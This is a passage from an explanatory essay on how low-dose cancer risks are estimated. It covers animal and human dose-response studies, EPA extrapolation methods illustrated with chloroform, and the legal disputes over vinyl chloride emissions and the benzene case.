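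One probable reason for the difference is the background tumour rate. Liver tumours are common in old mice. At 33 months, 8 of 23 untreated mice had one, while none of 24 had a bladder tumour. By the additivity argument, the liver curve should then be nearly straight at low doses, while the bladder curve can start out flat. Bladder tumours also probably depended more on continued exposure. Among mice that ate 150 ppm for nine months and then clean food until 24 months, 9 of 33 had liver tumours and 6 of 33 had bladder tumours. That is about two thirds as many liver tumours as in mice that ate 150 ppm throughout, but only a quarter as many bladder tumours. Faster division of bladder cells at high doses, which many toxicologists believe occurs, would explain this, since the effect would fade once the dosing stopped.

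Scientists disagreed about whether the data showed a threshold. The NCTR reported a nearly linear response and dismissed the idea of a threshold. A task force of the Society of Toxicology re-analysed the data, taking into account when each tumour appeared, and concluded that 2-AAF had no effect on the bladder below 60 ppm. Kodell, Gaylor and colleagues (1983) defended the original analysis in *Response to the society of toxicology task force re-examination*, arguing that the task force's model predicted too many bladder tumours in untreated mice and that the task force itself had failed to account properly for time.

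Some of the disagreement was about how to draw the graph. William Waddell plotted the tumours against the logarithm of the dose and concluded that both organs had thresholds. But even a straight line through zero looks flat and then bends upward on such a graph, because the logarithm stretches out the lowest doses. He also had to leave out the untreated mice, because zero has no logarithm. His critics pointed out this omission, and their objection seems decisive, because nobody can tell whether a dose adds tumours without knowing how many there would have been without it.

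### Rats and trout

Two later experiments fit the idea that the background matters. Richard Peto and his colleagues gave two nitrosamines, another family of carcinogens, to between 4,000 and 5,000 rats. According to Idahosa-Taylor, the rats already had a fair number of liver tumours without treatment, and below 1 ppm the extra liver tumours were roughly proportional to dose, with about 25 percent of rats affected at 1 ppm and 2.5 percent at 0.1 ppm. None of the untreated rats had oesophageal cancer, and its incidence did not appear to be proportional to dose at low doses. At the very lowest doses, however, Peto's team could find a trend only by pooling both sexes and both chemicals, and that trend was barely significant.

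George Bailey and his colleagues used 40,800 rainbow trout, which are cheaper to keep than rodents and rarely get liver cancer (about 1 in 1,000). They could detect added risks as small as 1 in 5,000. In their best-fitting model, cutting the dose to a tenth cut the risk of liver cancer about 190-fold, while a linear model would predict a tenfold cut. They estimated that the dose with a risk of 1 in a million was 500 to 1,500 times higher than the EPA's linear method implied. These results are strong evidence against a linear relationship between dose and risk for the chemical they tested in trout. But the risk in their fitted curve never reaches zero, and they had to extend the curve far below their data.

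Bailey's team also measured how much of the chemical had attached to the fishes' DNA, hoping this would predict tumours at doses too low to produce visible ones. It did not, because tumours declined much faster than DNA damage as the dose decreased. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* (2020) describes a similar pattern for MeIQx, a carcinogen that forms in cooked meat. In rats, damage to liver DNA was proportional to dose even at low doses, but tumours appeared only at very high ones. The review nevertheless concludes that the studies behind a claimed threshold for MeIQx are too weak to support it.

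### The atomic-bomb survivors

Most of what scientists know about radiation and cancer in people comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Life Span Study has followed about 120,000 people since the 1950s, according to *Radiation Overuse in Intensive Care Units*. The survivors received their doses almost instantly, in amounts ranging from nearly nothing to several grays. A gray (Gy) is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a milligray (mGy) is a thousandth of a gray. For X-rays and gamma rays, one gray corresponds to one sievert (Sv), the unit used in most radiation limits.

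The study's first report on deaths, in 1962, confirmed an excess of leukaemia but found no other effect of radiation. *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors* (2025) describes how reports in 1964 and 1965 then found extra deaths from solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood and lymph). Solid cancers take longer to develop than leukaemia, so the 1962 result was not proof of safety.

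*INWORKS*, a comparison by the Canadian nuclear regulator (CNSC), reports a recent estimate that a dose of 1 gray raises the survivors' rate of death from solid cancer by about 44 percent (0.44 per gray, with a 95 percent interval of 0.35 to 0.54). The estimate is precise largely because some survivors received high doses, and it is much less informative about low doses. *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* (2025) summarises an analysis of new cancers in which the increase was statistically significant in women at 125 to 175 milligrays but not at 20 to 125. In men it was not significant at any dose below 300 milligrays.

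The shape of the survivors' curve has also become less certain. Earlier analyses supported a straight line, but the newest ones suggest that the risk of solid cancer may curve upward, according to *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (2025). If so, a straight line drawn down from high doses overstates the risk at low ones. Nobody has explained the curvature, but it may partly reflect differences between types of cancer that a single line for all solid cancers can hide. The best fit for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, has a threshold at 0.63 grays, and a quadratic curve fits cancer of the oesophagus best.

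### Nuclear workers

Nuclear workers resemble the people whom radiation limits protect more closely than the survivors do, since they receive small doses over many years. One of the largest studies of them is INWORKS, which pools workers from France, Britain and the United States. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, followed 309,932 people for an average of 35 years, during which 28,089 died of solid cancer. Those with a recorded dose had accumulated 20.9 milligrays on average. The team estimated the slope for all the workers, and then again using only the data below certain doses:

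| Cumulative doses included | Added rate of solid cancer death per gray | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–400 mGy | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| 0–100 mGy | 1.12 | 0.45 to 1.80 |
| 0–50 mGy | 1.38 | 0.20 to 2.60 |
| 0–20 mGy | 1.30 | −1.33 to 4.06 |

At 0.52 per gray, the average dose raises a worker's rate of solid cancer death by about 1 percent. Since 9 percent of the workers died of solid cancer, this is an added risk of roughly 1 in 1,000, the same as in the rat example. Richardson and colleagues could detect a risk this small with far fewer than a million people because some workers had many times the average dose.

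If radiation caused cancer only above 100 milligrays, the slope below that dose should be about zero. The interval of 0.45 to 1.80 rules that out, unless the study is biased. The evidence is weaker below 50 milligrays, where a stricter 95 percent interval would reach roughly to zero. Below 20, the data fit anything from a protective effect to a risk nearly eight times the overall estimate. A threshold at 20 or 30 milligrays would fit every row of the table, because workers with doses just above it could produce the upward slope in the wider dose ranges.

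### Smoking, asbestos and old film badges

An effect of 1 percent is small enough that other causes of cancer could produce it. If workers with higher doses also smoked more, smoking would make radiation look more dangerous than it is. This is called confounding. Richardson and colleagues had no smoking records, so they left out lung cancer, which lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.46 per gray. They also looked at chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause. Its association with dose was small (0.12 per gray), but the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.68, so this check could have missed substantial confounding. Leaving out cancers of the lung and pleura, the two most closely linked to asbestos, gave an estimate of 0.43.

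Comparing the workers with the general public would introduce a different bias. Ganesh (2009), in *News and Events*, reports that 175,000 British radiation workers had lower death rates than the general population. This "healthy worker effect" arises because people have to be fairly healthy to get and keep a job. Richardson's team avoided most of it by comparing workers with one another, although healthier workers may stay longer and so accumulate higher doses.

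Errors in the doses are harder to deal with. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* describes an earlier study of 407,391 nuclear workers in 15 countries that found a raised risk of cancer death. The increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the Canadian workers, whose doses were uncertain. In INWORKS, the slope was 0.20 per gray among workers hired before 1958 and 1.22 among those hired later, when dose badges were better. Random errors in measuring dose usually flatten a slope, so the later figure may be nearer the truth. But the two groups also differ in other ways, such as how long ago they received their doses. The sixfold difference between their slopes is a reason not to put much weight on the exact figure of 0.52.

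Studies of other workers also give positive estimates, but the size varies. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, found 0.28 per sievert for cancers other than leukaemia among 167,003 British workers, with a 90 percent interval of 0.06 to 0.53. Many of these workers are also in INWORKS, so this is not independent confirmation. The slope for workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, was three to four times lower than the INWORKS figure, and their early doses are especially uncertain.

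The Million Person Study, which is still under way, is meant to include many more people by combining groups of American radiation workers and veterans. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that published results from it and from INWORKS support a linear relation for some types of cancer even at low doses. The article also notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no agreed alternative to the linear model in July 2026.

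### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest studies have not resolved what happens to cancer risk below 20 milligrays. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality* (2026), a study of people living near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, reports a 0.9 percent increase in cancer mortality for every 10 millisieverts, compared with about 0.5 percent in INWORKS. This result broadly agrees with the linear model, but a single slope fitted across all doses does not show the risk at the lowest ones.

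Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk*, looked for effects of radiation that lingered in Hiroshima after the explosion. They examined cancer deaths among 43,056 survivors by district and estimated the doses that would explain the excess deaths. These estimates assume the linear model, so they cannot test it. A 2026 commentary, *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*, questions whether anyone can infer a dose from the deaths it is supposed to explain, when smoking and other habits may also have differed between districts. If the lingering radiation was substantial, though, some survivors received more than the near-zero doses the Life Span Study assigns them.

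A study of 2,662 hospital patients with injuries shows how badly confounding can distort results from a small sample. *Dose-related association between radiation exposure from computed tomography (CT) scans* (2026) reports that patients who received the most radiation from CT scans later died of cancer at 3.35 times the rate of the others. Only 21 patients died of cancer, and the confidence interval runs from 1.20 to 9.38. At the INWORKS slope, an increase that large would take about 4.5 grays, which is far more than patients would get from scans during a hospital stay and would kill many people if received all at once. The patients who needed the most scans probably differed from the others in ways that affected their cancer risk.

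Studies that find no effect can be equally uninformative. *External ambient radiation exposure and cancer mortality trends* (2026) reports no measurable change in cancer deaths around the Qinshan nuclear power plant in China, where the estimated dose was at most 0.09 millisieverts a year. Over 70 years that comes to 6.3 millisieverts, which at the INWORKS slope would raise cancer deaths by about 0.3 percent. If a fifth of people die of cancer anyway, detecting that increase would require following more than four million people in each group for their whole lives.

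## How is a low-dose cancer risk calculated?

No study can detect an added cancer risk of 1 in a million, so the EPA calculates such risks from studies in which cancer was common enough to count, usually animal tests. Lin, Gold and Freedman note that using animal tests requires two extrapolations, from rats or mice to people and from high doses to low ones. The highest dose in a test is typically orders of magnitude above any dose the general population encounters.

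### Choosing the tumours and converting the dose

A chemical may cause liver tumours in female mice, kidney tumours in male rats and nothing in female rats. Under its 1986 cancer guidelines, the EPA preferred good human data if it had them. Otherwise it generally gave most weight to the acceptable animal results showing the greatest sensitivity, because people might be as sensitive as the most sensitive species. It also usually counted benign tumours that could turn malignant together with malignant ones. The EPA's 2005 guidelines allow more options, such as combining several datasets or presenting a range of results.

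Chloroform, which forms in tap water when chlorine reacts with organic matter, is a convenient example. *Comparison of cancer risk estimates based on a variety of risk assessment methodologies* (Gold, Gaylor and Slone, 2003) gives the kidney tumour counts from an experiment in which T. A. Jorgenson and colleagues gave male rats chloroform in their drinking water. The highest dose was 90 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg-day).

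A small animal generally processes chemicals faster for its size than a large one, so the same dose per kilogram is not equivalent in a rat and a person. The EPA's current default assumes that equivalent daily intakes are proportional to body weight raised to the power 3/4, which makes equivalent doses per kilogram inversely proportional to the fourth root of body weight. A 70-kilogram person weighs 140 times as much as a half-kilogram rat, and the fourth root of 140 is about 3.4, so 90 mg/kg-day in the rat is equivalent to about 26 mg/kg-day in the person.

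In 1986 the EPA instead scaled doses by body surface area, which is roughly proportional to body weight to the power 2/3. That method would divide the rat's dose by 5.2 and make chloroform look about one and a half times as potent in people as the newer scaling does. The EPA describes the newer scaling as an unbiased estimate rather than a cautious one.

### The multistage model

The next step is to fit a curve to the tumour counts. The standard curve comes from a theory that the British statistician Peter Armitage and the epidemiologist Richard Doll published in 1954 to explain why cancer becomes so much more common with age. They supposed that a cell must go through several changes in order before it becomes cancerous. If there are k changes and they happen at rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the cancer rate at age t is proportional to

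r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k × t^(k−1)

Death rates from many cancers rose with roughly the sixth power of age, which suggested about seven changes.

To bring in dose, suppose that a chemical speeds up some of these changes, so that each rate is a background value a plus a contribution bd from a dose d. With two changes, the product of the rates is

(a₁ + b₁d)(a₂ + b₂d) = a₁a₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)d + b₁b₂d²

With more changes there are higher powers of d. The probability of cancer over a lifetime of fixed length is then

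P(d) = 1 − exp[−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + … + q_k d^k)]

where none of the q's is negative. This is the multistage model. The constant q₀ accounts for tumours that occur without the chemical, and a model with only q₀ and q₁ is the one-hit model with a background added.

At low doses the q₁ term dominates, so the "linearized" multistage procedure, the default in the EPA's 1986 guidelines, calculates the added risk from that term alone. The assessor replaces the best estimate of q₁ with its upper 95 percent confidence limit, written q₁*, and calculates the added risk as q₁* × d.

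For the chloroform data, a model with terms up to d² gives a best estimate for q₁ of about 0.0032 per mg/kg-day and a q₁* of about 0.007. In other experiments, the tumour counts curve upward so strongly that the d² term alone fits them, and the best estimate of q₁ is zero. Even then, q₁* is above zero, because no experiment of ordinary size can rule out a small linear term. The procedure therefore produces a straight line at low doses whatever the data look like.

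### A straight line from the point of departure

Assessors now use a curve only within or near the range of the data, to find a point of departure, which is the lowest dose at which the data still support an estimate. Below that dose, they draw a straight line to zero by default.

The point of departure is often based on the dose that gives a 10 percent extra risk. Extra risk is the share of animals that get a tumour because of the chemical, among those that would not have had one anyway:

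extra risk = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

Here P₀ is the risk without the chemical. According to the EPA, a test with about 50 animals per group can generally support an estimate somewhere between 1 and 10 percent, and larger studies of people can go below 1 percent. To allow for chance in the tumour counts, assessors take the lower 95 percent confidence limit on the dose, often written LED₁₀. The slope of the line is

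slope = 0.1 / LED₁₀

Suppose the lower limit is 10 mg/kg-day. The slope is then 0.1/10, or 0.01 per mg/kg-day. A person who takes in 0.0001 mg/kg-day every day for life has an estimated added risk of

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

For a 70-kilogram adult, that dose is 7 micrograms a day. If it all comes from drinking water and the adult drinks two litres a day, the water contains 3.5 micrograms per litre. Dividing the risk by this concentration gives the unit risk for water, about 0.0000003 per microgram per litre.

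The unit risk for an airborne chemical is the estimated added lifetime risk of cancer from continuously breathing air that contains one microgram of it per cubic metre. The EPA's *Risk Assessment for Carcinogenic Effects* gives the example of a unit risk of 1.5 in a million. At one microgram per cubic metre, no more than 1.5 extra tumours would be expected among a million people exposed continuously for life. If the air beside a factory contains two micrograms per cubic metre, a regulator can multiply the unit risk by two to get an estimated added risk of 3 in a million.

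The standard figures assume an adult's intake. A nine-kilogram infant who drinks a litre of water a day gets 3.9 times as much per kilogram as that adult, so the EPA advises assessors to multiply the unit risk by 3.9 for that period of life. To calculate a lifetime risk, assessors usually average the dose over the whole lifetime, so seven years at a given dose counts the same as 70 years at a tenth of that dose. The EPA's guidelines cite modelling in which this averaging understates the risk two- to fivefold in some circumstances and overstates it in others.

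For chloroform, Gold and colleagues fitted the one-hit model and got a lower limit of 15 mg/kg-day. The slope is 0.1/15, or 0.0067, almost the same as the 0.007 from the 1986 procedure. They found that the old and new methods, both of which are in use, generally agree within about a factor of two. TERA's *Risk Methods* reports that almost all the cancer assessments in IRIS, the EPA's database of toxicity values, were based on the 1986 guidelines.

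The EPA's own lower limit for the same chloroform experiment was 23, which differs from the figure here mainly because the EPA made a different assumption about how much water the rats drank. The EPA also did not draw a straight line for chloroform, because it concluded that the chemical causes tumours only at doses that kill cells. The line here only illustrates the default method.

Linear extrapolation can give the same "safe" dose as the older safety-factor method, as Gold and colleagues point out. Under the linear method, dividing the LED₁₀ by 10,000 gives a dose with an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000. A toxicologist who believed in a threshold might divide the same LED₁₀ by four factors of ten: the customary two, a third for the step from a harmful dose to a harmless one, and a fourth for the sensitivity of children. The result is the same dose, but the toxicologist would consider it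 harmless.

### Three curves through the same rats

The straight line is a choice, and the data rarely test it. Another curve that toxicologists have used is the probit model, which assumes that each animal has its own threshold and that the logarithms of these thresholds follow a normal distribution. Extra risk at dose d is then

Φ(α + β ln d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and α and β are constants to be estimated from the data. The best fit to the chloroform counts has α = −3.04 and β = 0.58. The table shows how many rats with tumours each model predicts when fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method. The doses are the human equivalents.

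| Dose (mg/kg-day) | Rats | Observed with tumours | One-hit | Two-stage | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 301 | 5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2.9 | 313 | 6 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| 5.9 | 148 | 7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 13.2 | 48 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 26.5 | 50 | 7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

All three models fit the data well. The largest miss is about two rats out of 313, which could easily be due to chance. The models also give similar estimates of the dose that causes a 10 percent extra risk: 23 mg/kg-day for the one-hit, 22 for the two-stage and 21 for the probit. The main attraction of using a point of departure such as this one is that it hardly depends on which curve the assessor picks.

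The estimates diverge at doses below the range of the data. The next table gives the extra risk per million people, with the straight-line estimate from 15 mg/kg-day for comparison.

| Dose (mg/kg-day) | One-hit | Two-stage | Probit | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 3,300 | 1,200 | 6,700 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 320 | 6 | 670 |
| 0.01 | 45 | 32 | 0.006 | 67 |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 0.000001 | 6.7 |

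At a dose of a thousandth of a milligram, the one-hit model predicts a risk about four million times that predicted by the probit model. Testing more rats at the original doses, however many, would hardly help to choose between the models, because their curves nearly coincide there. Both the 1986 and the 2005 guidelines warn that closeness of fit to the observed tumours is a poor way to choose between models that fit adequately.

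The models' results differ less when a regulator sets a target risk and calculates the dose that meets it. For a risk of 1 in a million, that dose is 0.0002 mg/kg-day under the one-hit model and 0.05 mg/kg-day under the probit model. This difference of a little over 200-fold could still decide whether a factory can operate.

Even a cautious version of the probit model gives a much higher dose for the same low risk than the straight line does. An evaluation for Britain's Food Standards Agency describes an early proposal to follow a probit line down to a "virtually safe dose", with a risk as low as 1 in 100 million. Mantel and Bryan, who proposed this method, used a deliberately shallow slope, under which each tenfold cut in dose lowers the risk by one standard deviation. Starting from a 10 percent risk at 15 mg/kg-day, their slope reaches a risk of 1 in a million at about 0.005 mg/kg-day,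 while the straight line reaches it at 0.00015 mg/kg-day, over 30 times lower.

The choice of curve has to rest on biology, because the fit to the data can't settle it. The probit curve here assumes that the rats' background tumours arise independently of chloroform. If chloroform instead adds to the process that causes them, even a probit curve becomes nearly straight at low doses.

### Why the result is called an upper bound

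In 1986, the EPA called the result of the linearized procedure a "plausible upper limit" and wrote that the true risk was unknown and "may be as low as zero". It also asked assessors to round to one significant figure.

Several steps raise the risk estimate. One is using the most sensitive animals, which may be more sensitive than people. Another is using the confidence limit, which for chloroform lowers the 10 percent dose from 23 to 15 mg/kg-day and so raises the slope about 1.6-fold.

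The straight line usually matters much more. If the true curve bends upward, as the two-stage and probit curves do, a line from the point of departure to zero lies above it at every dose in between. The lower the dose, the larger the factor by which the line can overstate the risk. If the chemical has a threshold that applies to the whole population, the line still gives a positive added risk below that threshold, where the true added risk is zero.

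"95 percent confidence" describes the uncertainty from counting tumours in a limited number of animals, assuming that the model is right. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true human risk is below the upper bound. The EPA acknowledges that its upper bounds are not true statistical confidence limits, because they depend on assumptions about low doses that nobody can quantify. It thinks the actual risk is probably lower than the estimate but may be higher.

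### How the figure can be too low

According to the EPA's 2005 guidelines, a slope generally represents an upper bound on the average risk in a population, or on the risk to a randomly chosen person, but not the risk to someone who is highly susceptible. Suppose that one person in 20 is ten times as sensitive to a chemical as everyone else. If the average risk is 1 in a million, the sensitive people have a risk of about 7 in a million and the rest about 0.7 in a million. An upper bound may happen to cover some of that difference, but assessors don't calculate it from data on susceptibility.

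Age is a known source of such differences. Young animals are usually more sensitive to carcinogens, but standard animal tests begin when the animals are several weeks old and many of their organs are mature. Exposure to vinyl chloride around birth, for example, can cause tumours that do not appear in standard tests. For carcinogens that work by causing mutations, the EPA adjusts for this early sensitivity when it lacks specific data on children. It multiplies the risk by ten for exposure in the first two years and by three from then until age 16. For someone exposed at a constant dose for 70 years, the total is (2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54)/70, or about 1.7 times the unadjusted risk.

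Studies of workers can also understate risk because workers are healthier than average and their exposure records contain random errors. A study that covers only men will miss breast or ovarian cancers that the chemical causes in women. An assessor may also base the slope on only some of the tumour types the chemical caused.

A straight line can also fall below the true curve. Some chemicals are harmful only after the body converts them into something else. If that conversion reaches its maximum rate at high doses, increasing the dose further does little extra harm. The true curve then rises steeply at first and flattens, and a line drawn to zero dose from a point on the flat part runs below it. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) notes that the Weibull model, in which risk depends on dose raised to a power, can take this "supralinear" shape, but the one-stage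 and multistage models cannot. The EPA's 2016 estimate for ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, has a steeper slope at low exposures than at high ones.

### How much of the answer comes from the test?

Another criticism is that the potency figure reflects the design of the experiment as much as the chemical. Toxicologists set the top dose in a cancer test at about the most the animals can tolerate without dying early or becoming seriously ill. These tests miss small increases in tumours, and tumours rarely develop in every animal. For nearly all chemicals that test positive, the 10 percent dose is therefore fairly close to the top dose.

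Gold and colleagues had earlier compared results for 139 rodent carcinogens and found that they could generally estimate the LED₁₀ to within a factor of ten, without tumour counts, by dividing the top dose by seven. For chloroform, this method gives 3.8 mg/kg-day, while the tumour data give 15. An analysis from the National Academies found a correlation of 0.94 between the logarithms of the top dose and of the upper-bound slope from the multistage model. One could predict the slope from the top dose alone to within about a factor of eight in either direction, 95 percent of the time.

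The design partly creates the correlation, so it is weak evidence that toxic chemicals are more potent carcinogens. It does suggest that a cancer test adds less information about potency than its cost and two-year duration might imply. Gold and colleagues report that repeated tests of the same chemical vary about fourfold around the median, so a twofold difference between two chemicals' slopes is very weak evidence that their potencies differ.

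### The argument over caution

Critics of the method often say that modest precautions combine into an extreme one. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of four uncertain, independent quantities with the same spread on a logarithmic scale. If an assessor chooses a value for each that has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the product has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low.

The calculation is correct, but its assumptions often don't hold. The scaling from rats to people is meant to give a middle estimate, not a cautious one, and some omissions, such as childhood exposure, lower the figure. Most of the uncertainty is in the shape of the dose-response curve at low doses, and nobody has a probability distribution for that. The critics are probably right that the typical figure is too high for the average person, but they can't say by how much.

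An upper bound on risk suits a regulator who wants to identify exposures too small to worry about, because the true risk is unlikely to exceed it. It works less well for ranking chemicals, since sparse data can give a poorly studied chemical a higher upper bound than a well-studied one that is more dangerous. It is also unsuitable for comparing costs with benefits, because multiplying it by the number of people exposed gives an upper bound on the number of cancers rather than the expected number. In 1997 the EPA's science advisers recommended that the agency routinely give a central estimate together with upper and lower limits, and the 2005 guidelines ask assessors to do so where practicable.

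A central estimate from a single curve would not help much, however. In the chloroform example, moving from the upper bound to the best one-hit estimate changes the slope only 1.6-fold, while moving to the probit curve changes the risk at a low dose by a factor of millions. A regulator who wants an expected number of cancers has to decide how likely each curve is. Suppose she gives the probit curve a 90 percent chance of being right and the one-hit curve 10 percent. At 0.001 mg/kg-day, the one-hit estimate is 4.5 in a million and the probit estimate is negligible, so the expected risk is about 0.45 in a million. This is only ten times lower than the one-hit estimate, even though she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is negligible, because nearly all of the expected risk comes from the 10 percent chance that the one-hit curve is right.

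## Did the Clean Air Act require zero emissions?

A linear no-threshold model assigns some risk to every emission of a carcinogen, however small. The EPA therefore could not name a harmless level when section 112 of the Clean Air Act called for an "ample margin of safety". Environmental groups chose not to sue when the EPA declined to ban asbestos emissions in 1973, but they did sue over vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. Workers who breathed it had developed angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, and the EPA thought people living near the factories might be at risk too.

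The EPA proposed a limit on vinyl chloride in December 1975. In its notice, which the federal judge Robert Bork (1987) later quoted at length in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, the agency called vinyl chloride "an apparent non-threshold pollutant" and said that, without strong evidence to the contrary, it would assume that no concentration of a carcinogen in the air was free of risk.

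The EPA saw two ways to read section 112. The first required a ban on all emissions, because only zero offered "absolute safety". The EPA considered this "neither desirable nor necessary", since a ban could close a whole industry to remove a risk "of unknown dimensions". The second reading, which the EPA chose, let the agency require the best available technology where a ban would cause widespread closures at a cost "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk. Factories would then have to cut emissions as far as the best control equipment allowed.

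In an internal memo, *EPA Proposed Standard for Vinyl Chloride Plant Emissions* (1975), Monsanto's medical department wrote that it expected the proposed limit to have little or no effect on the company's business. It described the reasoning behind the proposal as "of more concern".

### What the best equipment could do

The final rule, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1976), limited the gas in many of the factories' exhaust streams to 10 parts per million and was expected to cut total emissions by about 95 percent. About 4.6 million people lived within five miles of the plants. Using a linear model, the agency estimated that each year of uncontrolled emissions would eventually cause from less than one to 20 cases of cancer among them. A probit model gave rates 10 to 100 times lower.

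Cutting emissions of the gas by 95 percent lowers the linear model's highest estimate to one cancer a year. Among 4.6 million people, that is an average risk of about 15 in a million over a 70-year lifetime.

The EPA expected the controls to cost $198 million to install and $70 million a year to run. At the linear model's highest estimate, the running costs alone come to about $3.7 million for each cancer prevented. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, the figure would be about $370 million. Whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit depends largely on the shape of a dose-response curve that nobody could observe. The agency avoided this difficulty in the final rule by comparing the cost of controls with the amount of gas they kept out of the air, rather than with the cancers they prevented. It rejected some companies' request to set limits by weighing costs against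 benefits, and said it could consider costs only "to a very limited extent".

It also gave four reasons for not banning emissions. Vinyl products were useful and hard to replace, a ban would put people out of work, equipment could already remove most of the gas, and manufacturers would turn to substitutes that nobody had studied thoroughly and that might also be harmful. Only the last reason concerns health, so even a regulator forbidden to consider costs could take it into account.

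### The argument for zero

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that section 112 required the Administrator to protect health and did not mention cost or technology. If every amount of a pollutant does some harm, zero is the only limit that leaves any margin of safety. The EPA's rule would accept whatever risk remained with the best available equipment, whether small or large.

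The two sides settled in 1977. The EPA proposed to lower the limit from 10 parts per million to 5 and to make zero its long-term goal, and the group called this a compromise. The agency then took no final action for more than seven years. In January 1985 it withdrew the proposal, saying no technology had been shown to do consistently and significantly better than the existing rule required. Another advocacy group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), went to court.

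Judge Skelly Wright accepted much of the environmental groups' case when he dissented in part from Bork's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), the first ruling in the lawsuit. He pointed out that when Congress wanted the EPA to consider technology and cost, as in the section on new factories, it said so. Section 112 also let the President exempt a plant for two years if the necessary technology did not exist and national security required the plant to stay open. Wright thought this exemption made little sense if the Administrator could already relax a limit for lack of technology. He added that Congress had set standards that industry could not yet meet to make companies invent better equipment.

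These are good reasons to think that Congress meant to exclude cost, but they do not show that it required zero emissions. A regulator who looks only at health might still decide that some risks are too small to matter. Wright himself asked only that the EPA reconsider its decision on health grounds.

A requirement of zero would have reached far beyond vinyl chloride. In 1979 the EPA listed activities that it would end if the agency applied it to every pollutant without a threshold:

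- generating electricity from coal or nuclear energy
- making steel
- mining, smelting or refining virtually any mineral
- manufacturing synthetic organic chemicals
- refining, storing or dispensing petroleum products.

Burning coal, for instance, releases traces of arsenic and radioactive elements. But the list describes an immediate, universal ban, and some environmentalists had instead asked the EPA to ban vinyl products that already had substitutes and phase out the rest as substitutes appeared.

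Section 112 was so strict that it may also have protected fewer people than its supporters hoped. Once the EPA listed a pollutant as hazardous, it had about a year to issue final limits, with no clear authority to consider their cost. Graham argues that this made officials reluctant to list pollutants at all. Under President Carter, the agency listed three pollutants and completed standards for none of them. By the mid-1980s it was studying 37 priority pollutants, and estimates of the cancers they caused ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

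### Benzene and the word "safe"

The Supreme Court had meanwhile considered a similar problem with workplace exposure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered its limit for benzene, which is found in petrol and causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. The Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*.

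Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He observed that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, although both carry some risk. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that the existing limit left workers with a significant risk of harm. It could not infer a significant risk merely from the absence of a known threshold.

Only four of the nine justices supported this reading. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice between lives and money to an agency. Lower courts still adopted Stevens's interpretation of the word "safe".

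Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of death from cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. But if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it.

The two risks differ by a factor of a million, but they aren't directly comparable because the first is for a single drink and the second is for a habit. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 of them. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000, or about an eighth of the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. If all 227 million Americans in 1980 drank that much, the risk he considered obviously trivial would cause about one death a day, or some 400 a year.

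Stevens said that the requirement of a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and he left OSHA to decide where between his two examples a risk became significant.

### A ruling against both sides

The vinyl chloride case reached the federal appeals court in Washington, which at first upheld the EPA. Writing for two of three judges in 1986, Bork argued that the agency had to be able to consider something besides health. He reasoned that science would never prove a carcinogen harmless at any level above zero, so a regulator who considered only health would accept no uncertainty and always choose zero. He thought cost and technology were natural factors to consider in choosing a level above zero.

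The full court then reheard the case, and in July 1987 Bork wrote a new opinion that rejected the positions of both the NRDC and the EPA.

Judge Bork rejected the NRDC's argument partly because of the word "safety". Following the benzene case, he held that a safe level could carry some risk. He added that engineers use safety margins to allow for uncertainty, and that a regulator who must choose zero whenever there is uncertainty has no margin to set. Apart from mercury, every pollutant that the EPA had listed or intended to list under section 112 was a carcinogen without a known threshold. On the NRDC's reading, then, Congress had asked the Administrator to judge what margin was "ample" but had almost never given him a choice.

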